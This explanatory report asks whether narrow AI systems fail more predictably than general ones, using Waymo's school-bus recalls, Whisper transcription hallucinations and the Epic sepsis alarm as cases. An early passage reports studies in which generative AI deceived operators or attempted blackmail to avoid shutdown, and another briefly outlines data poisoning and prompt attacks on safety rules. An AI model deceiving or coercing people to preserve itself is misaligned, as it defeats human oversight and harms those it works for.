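# Do narrow, specialized AI models fail more predictably than general models at their boundaries?

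## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A narrow model, such as an alarm that scores hospital patients for sepsis or a program that plays Go, learns one task or one kind of data from the start. A general model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from broad data and then serves for many tasks, including some that nobody had in mind during training. Many products are specialized systems, which fall between the two. They are general models that a developer has adapted to one field through further training (fine-tuning), a library of documents to draw on, or instructions alone.

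All of these systems have a boundary, the limit of the inputs and conditions they were built, trained or approved for. An input is outside the boundary if it is unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), such as a thick regional accent for a speech recognizer trained on newsreaders. A request is also outside the boundary if it isn't part of the system's job (out-of-scope), such as a question about a rash for a bank's chatbot, even though the chatbot may well be able to answer it.

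A common argument in AI safety and policy is that narrow models are safer because people better understand how they fail. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a simple example from 1998, when he trained a neural network on even numbers and found that it failed systematically on odd ones. Anyone who knows that the training set held only even numbers can guess where the network will fail without running it. But narrowness does not prevent the failure from being silent, because a simple network returns an output for any number it receives, and nothing in the output marks it as wrong.

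### The advocates' arguments

Marcus has since become a prominent critic of general-purpose AI. In a 2025 New York Times essay, excerpted under the heading *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he cited studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or attempted blackmail when its continued operation was threatened. He wrote that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the driving software of the robotaxi company Waymo "won't misbehave that way" because their operating parameters are much narrower.

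This argument is hard to dispute, but it rules out only certain kinds of failure. AlphaFold outputs atomic coordinates, which can't be used to blackmail anyone, but knowing this doesn't help a chemist tell which of its predicted structures are wrong. Marcus (2025) also gives a different reason for preferring narrow tools in *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential*, writing that tools engineered for particular problems are often more effective. That is a claim about accuracy, and it could be true of a tool whose few mistakes follow no pattern.

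*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives a longer defence, based on security and engineering practice. Its security argument concerns the attack surface, which is all the places where an attacker can interfere with a system. Attackers can poison the training data, and the usual protection is to discard examples that lie far from the rest. In a model with very many parameters, honest examples also lie far from one another, so a poisoner can change the model a lot without standing out. Privacy suffers too, because the leading method for protecting it adds a little noise to every parameter at each update. Attackers can also use the prompt, and the more text a model accepts, the more material they have for bypassing its safety rules. General models also need highly mixed training data, mostly from web crawls, in which malicious or sensitive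 items are harder to spot.

Most of this follows from size and mixed data, and a model that does a single job can still be large and trained on mixed data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a system offering one service, such as recommending content, may contain trillions of parameters. Such a system is specialised by their definition, but their security argument implies that it is still vulnerable.

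The engineering argument is about modularity. Engineers divide a complex system into parts with clearly defined duties so that they can test each part on its own and, in some cases, prove it correct. The paper's example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It does one thing, cryptographers have studied it for decades, and most modern software relies on it. A clear duty also shows how little access a part needs. A model that only turns inputs into outputs doesn't need the internet, the file system or the webcam, and if someone hacks it, the direct damage is limited to whatever access it had. The paper also cautions that when a language model's output goes straight into email replies, an attacker can use it to spread a spam worm, however few privileges the model itself has.

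K. Eric Drexler had made a related proposal for very advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarizes the main safety concern in this framework as large collections of AI services rather than a single agent. One service might model the world, another might plan and a third might make decisions. Each has limited resources and pursues only a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. The framework also allows for services that develop and train other services.

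Both proposals usefully limit what any one component can do. But limiting each service leaves open what happens when one passes a wrong output to the next. Tight access rights are also more a feature of a model's surroundings than of the model itself, so an engineer can get much of the same protection by running a general model without internet or file access.

The last part of the case is specification, a precise statement of what a module does well and what it cannot do safely. In ordinary software, a type system lets the programmer declare what inputs a function accepts, and the compiler rejects violations before the program runs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that learned systems are poorly suited to this. Some tasks are too complex to specify, because a formal specification is itself a program that checks other programs, and for many tasks it may need more than a million lines of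 code. For other tasks, such as moderating online content, people disagree about what the right output is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying the governance instead, meaning who decides what the system should do and by what procedure. That may be sensible, but it does not identify the inputs on which the system will fail. So the part of the argument that bears most directly on predictable failure works well for a hash function and much less well for a narrow model trained on data.

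They also discuss hypertelia, the biological term for an organ so overgrown that it hinders the animal. Similarly, a tool too closely fitted to one setting can stop working properly outside it. A narrow model's boundary would then be easier to draw, but a smaller change in setting would be enough to cross it.

Stein's paradox is a statistical reason to doubt that specialized models will be more accurate than general ones. It shows that when estimating three or more quantities, even unrelated ones, using all the measurements together can give a lower total expected error than using each measurement separately. Suppose ten quantities are each measured once, with random noise of variance 1. If each measurement is used as the estimate for its own quantity, the expected squared errors add up to 10. The James–Stein estimator instead multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/S, where S is the sum of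 the squares of all ten measurements. Its total expected squared error is lower whatever the true values are, and is only 2 if they are all zero.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that pooling may take far more computation and that the theorem assumes the data is safe to learn from. A third limit matters more for failures at the boundary. The guarantee covers the total error, not the error on each quantity. Suppose nine of the true values are zero and the tenth is 5. The total error still falls, to about 8, but the expected error on the tenth rises from 1 to about 2.7. Ten noisy numbers are much simpler than a language model, so this example should not be read as a forecast, but it shows that pooling can improve the average while making the unusual case worse.

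### Three senses of "narrow"

Advocates of narrow AI do not all define "narrow" the same way. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superhuman general AI, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, but they show that the count depends on how its use is described. When a language model translates posts on a social network, its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description.

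It is clearer to consider a system's training data, task and permitted use separately, because it can be narrow in one and broad in another. A bank's chatbot that runs on a large language model is narrow only in its permitted use. The underlying model was trained on much of the web and can write poems or computer code, and instructing it to discuss bank accounts doesn't remove those abilities. A speech recognizer trained only on audiobooks has narrow data and a narrow task, but its permitted use is broad if the seller offers it for any recording.

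Each kind of narrowness also limits something different. A narrow task restricts what an output can look like, which is Marcus's point about blackmail. Narrow permitted use restricts where an error can do harm, if something enforces the limit. Narrow training data may make the boundary easier to describe, but it also leaves more inputs outside it. The audiobook recognizer has the worst combination, narrow training data and broad permitted use, so its customers will give it speech unlike its training data every day without breaking any rule.

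### What would count as a predictable failure

"Predictable" needs the same treatment. Someone who wants to rely on a system needs to know four things about its errors. Location is which inputs cause them. Form is what the error looks like, such as a garbled word, a missing alarm or an invented court case. Warning is whether the system signals the error when it happens. Reach is how much harm can follow, which depends on what the system is connected to and how many copies are running. A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, the inputs that the even-number network gets wrong are easy to describe, but the network gives no warning when it fails.

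Accuracy is a separate matter. It is the share of outputs that are right, and it leaves out where the wrong ones fall.

Researchers mostly measure warning with two numbers, calibration and AUROC. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case may be a patient with sepsis or, when the score is a warning, a wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

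A system can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose another system is wrong half the time, and reports 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. Its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a user who knew where to put the cut-off could catch every error, but one who took 98% at face value would be badly misled.

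A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Usually the system abstains, meaning it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. A hypothetical example shows how much abstention can help, and why accuracy alone is a poor guide to that benefit.

Two systems each make 100 errors in 1,000 queries. In the clustered system, 90 of the errors fall in a recognizable group of 150 queries. In the scattered system, the errors are spread evenly across all the queries. The operator sends those 150 queries to a person and lets the system answer the other 850. The last column of the table adds a scattered system that makes half as many errors.

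| | Clustered | Scattered | Scattered, half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 1,000 queries | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Errors left in the 850 the system answers | 10 | 85 | about 42 |
| Error rate among those 850 | 1.2% | 10% | 5% |
| AUROC of group membership as a warning | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The clustered and scattered systems are equally accurate before anyone intervenes. Afterwards, the scattered system has more than eight times as many errors left as the clustered one. The improved system starts with half as many errors, but still ends up with about four times as many as the clustered one.

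To achieve this saving, the person also has to handle 60 queries that the clustered system would have got right. The saving also depends heavily on the group being recognizable, meaning that a person or a piece of software can identify it before the answer goes out. Finding a pattern in errors afterwards is much easier and is much weaker evidence of predictability. Clustering also doesn't protect accuracy when conditions change. If the difficult group grew from 150 queries in 1,000 to 400, and the error rates inside and outside it stayed the same, the clustered system's errors would rise from 100 to about 247, even though they would be just as predictable as before.

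A fair test of the advocates' claim would therefore run a narrow and a general system on the same inputs, on both sides of the boundary, and have people commit in advance to predictions of where each will fail. Few studies do all of this, so much of the evidence must come from comparisons that do only part of it.

### A declared boundary: Waymo and the school buses

Self-driving cars are a useful example of a boundary because their makers have to write it down. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may operate, including roads, weather, hours and speeds. Waymo classes its software as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 system handles all of the driving without human help, but only within restricted areas or conditions,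 and that it should come to a safe stop by itself if something fails. This is a strong form of narrow permitted use, since the operator can keep the car from going anywhere else.

The domain marks out where the maker expects the car to drive safely, but does not guarantee that it will. In the autumn of 2025, for example, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. In October the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

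Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The fault came from combining two parts that don't sound dangerous alone. Waymo identified it in October while analysing a rise in such incidents.

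The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Because all the cars ran the same software, the whole fleet got the fault from one release and then received one update, rolled out between November 5 and 17.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it described its fixes as sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But on January 12, 2026, on a clear, dry morning in Austin, another Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.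 The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. The software did give a warning and pass the case to a person, but the person got it wrong. The worked example above assumed that this would not happen.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. Bot Mutiny (2026) points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since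 March.

None of this involved blackmail, so it doesn't contradict what Marcus wrote, but it does show how little his argument covers. The failure was simple in form, and it is now easy to say that it occurred around stopped school buses with their signals on. But it happened on ordinary city streets, within the declared conditions of one of the two systems Marcus chose as examples, and Waymo released the software without catching it.

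The declared domain has been more useful as a remedy. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A November recall covered 4,488 cars and followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. According to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, the company had no final fix, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. An operator that knows roughly where its system fails can stop running it there before understanding why it fails. Texas authorities had asked for a similar withdrawal around schools a year earlier.

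## Speech recognition: models trained on one kind of recording against Whisper

When OpenAI released Whisper, a broadly trained speech model, in 2022, it also tested several audiobook-trained speech recognizers on other kinds of recordings. The audiobook models learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, which contains just under 1,000 hours of read speech. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, in English and 96 other languages. Whisper can also translate into English, but both kinds of model mainly turn speech into text, so they differ more in the breadth of their training data than in the breadth of their tasks.

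### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate, the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the nurse will call you back on Tuesday" and the transcript reads "the nurse will call back on Thursday", one word is missing and one is wrong, out of eight, so the rate is 25%. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%.

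*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, the LibriSpeech model whose score on LibriSpeech was closest to Whisper's. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech. On 13 other sets of recordings, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The rates were 35.6% and 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English, and 67.6% and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

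Matching the models on their audiobook scores rules out the explanation that Whisper was simply the stronger recognizer overall. With those scores equal, its lead on other recordings must come from how each model handles a change of recording. A buyer who had only the LibriSpeech audiobook scores would have had no reason to expect that lead.

Matching doesn't show which difference between the models is responsible, though. Whisper was trained on far more transcribed audio, as well as more varied audio, and has a different design. A small amount of varied audio doesn't seem to be enough. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on about 3,400 hours drawn from the same mixed data, its average error on English was 30.5%, against 9.9% with all of the data. They also developed the software that standardizes spelling before scoring. They built it alongside Whisper, and on a few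 test sets it helped Whisper more than an independent version did.

Many of the models trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper on LibriSpeech recordings with little added noise. But when Radford and colleagues added pub chatter, all the LibriSpeech models did worse than Whisper once the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise.

The 13 other sets rank in almost the same order of difficulty for both models, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Distant microphones and overlapping talk are hard for both, and clear reading is easy for both. Although no one could have guessed from the audiobook score how much trouble each kind of recording would cause, anyone could have guessed roughly which kinds would be hard, about as well for Whisper as for the narrow model.

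### Sentences that nobody said

Radford and colleagues also listed an error they called "complete hallucination", in which the transcript is entirely unrelated to the audio. It was therefore public from the start that Whisper could fail this way, but not how often it did or what the hallucinated transcripts contained.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews, totaling nearly 40 hours. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the audio through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023 and looked for passages that differed between the runs and went beyond what the speaker had said. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%, about one for every 13 minutes of audio. This is probably an undercount, because the method would miss invented text that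 was the same in both runs.

In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript got most of this right, then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The second run added a different instruction about dipping sticks in egg wash. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, imitated a broadcaster, or linked to websites.

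Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, against 15% in the control group, and a larger silent share was associated with more inventions in a statistical model that also accounted for age, education and other traits. But among speakers with aphasia, the silent share was nearly the same in segments with inventions (42.4% on average) as in the rest (40.6%). An operator could therefore have identified the speakers at higher risk but not the transcripts that contained invented text.

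Koenecke and colleagues contrast these inventions with ordinary mishearings. They argue that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", whereas an invented sentence reads like any other. That seems right for many errors, but they did not test it on readers, and some mishearings are just as hard to spot. For example, a recognizer that writes "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams" makes a plausible and dangerous error. The narrow model's errors are more likely to look like errors, but readers can't rely on noticing them.

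Transcription errors can also cause harm beyond the transcript itself. Fortune (2024) reported that hospitals were using speech-to-text models, including Whisper, to transcribe medical appointments, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in decision-making contexts. One transcript included a drug that doesn't exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

By December 2023, after an update to Whisper, its transcripts of only 12 of the 187 segments still contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, which favored the competitors when they ran the same segments through five other companies' services. They found no invented text in those transcripts and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but later work has found it in other companies' models too.

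### Breadth or design?

Whisper's encoder turns the audio into numbers, and its decoder then writes the transcript one piece at a time, using both the audio and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a language model, so when the audio provides little information, it can continue with likely text that the audio doesn't support. The wav2vec 2.0 model in OpenAI's comparison uses a method called CTC instead of such a decoder. CTC scores the possible letters for each short slice of sound.

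This difference matters a great deal when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) played 8,732 clips of city noise to Whisper large-v3, a later version of Whisper, and to a CTC model. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC model for 13.5%. But broad training alone doesn't make a model invent fluent text. *OWSM-CTC* (2024) describes a broadly trained CTC model that handles transcription, translation and language identification. Given random noise, it produced mostly punctuation marks, while Whisper produced what looked like meaningful text.

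The decoder may also help make Whisper so accurate on unfamiliar recordings, as Radford and colleagues suspected. If so, removing it to prevent invented text may lead to more misheard words.

On recordings that do contain speech, the narrow model's advantage is much less clear. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including another matched pair, HuBERT and Whisper large-v3, which both had a 2.2% word error rate on LibriSpeech. HuBERT, which also lacks a text-writing decoder, was trained to transcribe from LibriSpeech. GPT-4o mini, a general language model, compared the transcripts with the correct text and labeled some as hallucinated.

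| Recordings | Word error rate: HuBERT | Word error rate: Whisper | Marked as hallucinated: HuBERT | Marked as hallucinated: Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Medical conversations | 32.2% | 19.2% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Meetings | 44.4% | 23.4% | 29.5% | 10.1% |
| US Supreme Court | 30.2% | 18.8% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Speech in the home | 58.5% | 32.4% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
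| Conversational speech | 21.3% | 15.5% | 2.4% | 7.9% |

Whisper had a lower hallucination rate than HuBERT on nine of the 12 test sets other than LibriSpeech, but its rate relative to its word errors was higher than HuBERT's on nine of the 12. HuBERT, the narrow model, made so many more errors that it often hallucinated more, even though its errors were less likely to be hallucinations. The hallucination labels are rough because GPT-4o mini, which assigned them, was given only text and could easily mistake a badly garbled phrase for an invented one. Its labels matched a human rater's 60% of the time, while two human raters agreed 71% of the time.

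Fitting a recognizer to one setting can still help. *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024) found that a wav2vec 2.0 model given extra training on classroom audio mostly matched or beat a Whisper model of similar size on noisy classroom recordings. Unlike the adapted model, Whisper hallucinated badly on the babble of children.

### What sets off current models

Whisper is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% in all three groups. Published hallucination rates for Whisper vary enormously, partly because researchers disagree on whether to count that full stop.

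The rate of these failures also varies with the recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where large-v3 wrote words over audio without speech or repeated itself at length. He found these failures in 54.7% of clips from a collection of unedited YouTube audio, 0.41% from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed to the speech, and 0.01% from carefully prepared read speech. A developer who tests only on clean recordings will therefore see very few of them.

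The words a model invents are often easy to predict. More than half of the city-noise clips in Wang and colleagues' test were transcribed as the single word "so". In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the text that seven models, three from Nvidia, invented when transcribing real company earnings calls. On average, a model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions, and every model invented "thank you", "okay" and "you". The rest are harder to predict and can matter more. A language model rated over a quarter of the inventions as severe distortions of meaning, even for the models that mostly inserted harmless filler. Barański and colleagues deliberately chose difficult clips, so the share with inventions, 21% to 44% depending on the model, doesn't apply to ordinary calls.

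Some newer recognizers attach an audio encoder to a large language model, which makes further kinds of error possible. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collects cases in which such systems translate speech they should transcribe, or carry out an instruction spoken in the recording. A CTC recognizer that only picks letters for slices of sound can't follow an instruction, so in this case the narrow task rules out a whole form of failure, as Marcus says it does. In tests reported in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing whispered speech, three recent systems from other developers still wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

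Developers can reduce how often Whisper invents text, but a crude fix replaces one silent failure with another. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on noise paired with empty transcripts, it output nothing for noise 99.99% of the time, but its word error rate on speech was 100%. Retraining only the three parts of the decoder most responsible for the invented text cut the rate of invention on noise to 15.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on LibriSpeech.

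Zolkepli found a milder version of the same problem in a public model that its makers had adapted to Malay using extra non-speech audio. The model wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68% for the model it was adapted from. Missing speech may be harder to notice than invented speech because it leaves nothing in the transcript to check.

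A second Malay model shows how matching models on a shared test can mislead when the test is too narrow. It equalled Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech, with a word error rate of 3.5%. Across 58 languages, however, its median character error rate, which counts letters instead of words, was 105%, against 7.5% for large-v3. Specializing had greatly reduced the range of languages the model could transcribe, and testing on LibriSpeech couldn't detect this because its recordings are all in English.

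Zolkepli's own remedy was to train on silence and noise, and on synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that the model also learned when to write them. His best version wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered more real phrases than before. It still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without speech, and its error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

### How well the inventions can be detected

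Whisper calculates signals that could serve as a warning, including a probability that nobody is speaking and an average probability for the words it has written. Radford and colleagues had already found that the first is not enough on its own. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested both, together with a measure of repetition, on the earnings-call data. Whisper's own signals had an F1 score of 23.6%, and a detector that used only the transcript and simple checks against the audio had a score of 37.7%. The F1 score combines the share of inventions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

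Whisper's internal activity contains more useful information. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) showed that a simple classifier can use it to tell speech from non-speech, even where Whisper transcribes both with confidence. Jasiński and colleagues trained a detector on such activity that had an AUROC of 0.85 on their test recordings. It caught 67% of the inventions, and 58% of its alarms were correct. Adding comparisons with a correct transcript raised the AUROC to 0.90, but a correct transcript isn't normally available when a recognizer is needed.

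Even the internal detector would be less helpful on ordinary recordings, where inventions are rarer. Its published scores imply that it raised a false alarm on about 9% of the transcripts without inventions. If that rate held for 1,000 clips and 14 of them contained inventions, the share Koenecke and colleagues found in 2023, the detector would flag about 94 clips for a person to check. Only nine of those would contain invented text, and the detector would miss the other five clips with inventions.

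## A hospital sepsis alarm moved from one hospital to another

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. It is narrower than any of the speech recognizers, since its data, task and permitted use all concern hospital patients who may develop sepsis. Its boundary is harder to see, because a hospital that installs the alarm is using it as intended, even though its patients, laboratories and treatment practices differ from those of the hospitals that supplied the training data. Studies of the alarm don't compare it with a general model, so they can't settle which kind fails more predictably, but they do show how much anyone could have known in advance about how a very narrow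 model would fail.

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs come from the patient's record and include vital signs, laboratory results, demographics and medication orders. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

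The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). A lower threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Staff see the alert as a pop-up warning when they open the patient's chart.

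### The test at Michigan

By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had the alarm. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The alarm's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

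At Michigan's threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff who re-examined a patient every time the score reached 6 would have needed 109 checks to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but the alarm would miss even more sepsis cases.

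### Learning from the doctors

Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from hospital billing codes, which departments and hospitals assign differently, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. So Epic's figures and Michigan's partly measure different things, and a hospital that read only the fact sheet couldn't have known that.

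A more basic problem was that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 stays at Michigan to measure how much of the alarm's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from such orders. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also left out scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria.

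The last figure may slightly understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while the others stayed for days and had much longer to reach a high score by chance. The model also had less data early in a stay. Even so, an alarm that does well only after staff have started to act isn't much use to them.

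Anyone who saw antibiotic orders on the list of inputs could have predicted that the model would fail for patients whose doctors didn't yet suspect an infection. Those are the patients the alarm is meant to help. A simple model with fixed weights is in principle easy to inspect, but only for people with access to it. This model was proprietary, and the Michigan researchers complained of its opacity.

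Other hospitals had similar trouble. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 encounters at two public emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, version 1 caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median lead time of zero minutes. They suspect that their patients, who were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, differed from those in Epic's training data, but they didn't test whether that explained the result. Much of it could also be because doctors were already treating sepsis without an alert.

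### Sicker hospitals, and a sicker year

The model performed worse at some hospitals than at others. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. As Malcom summarizes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. They thought the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

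The same difficulty arises inside a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Some of that gap could reflect different numbers of patients. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association across all nine services. Scores based on fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables weakened, while machine learning models held up better. Fixed rules are about as narrow and transparent as a system can be, but in this hospital their transparency didn't make the scores reliable across services.

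A sepsis model can also cross its boundary without moving to a new hospital if the patients change, as they did when COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from version 1 across four health systems, at a threshold of 6 and with at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period, partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group behind. But cancellations alone can't explain why the total number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363.

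Many of those alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can make people just as ill as a bacterial infection, but Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. The alarm was still a poor fit, because hospitals had built their responses to it around bacterial sepsis and had few staff to spare. The software didn't signal that conditions had changed. Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were, a quick remedy like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways.

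### Predictable, or only explicable afterwards?

The nine-hospital pattern makes sense in hindsight, but people could easily have guessed the opposite, for example that a model would do better where sepsis was more common. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint on a rival model, even cites the nine-hospital study as having found the opposite, with worse results where sepsis was rarer.

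A better test of its predictability is whether it holds at new sites, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. The study covers version 2, which Epic released in 2022. This version replaces the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, as all four health systems in the study had done. The results cover 227,091 encounters from just after each system switched to the new version.

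| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic center | One academic center | Six, academic and community | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
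| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

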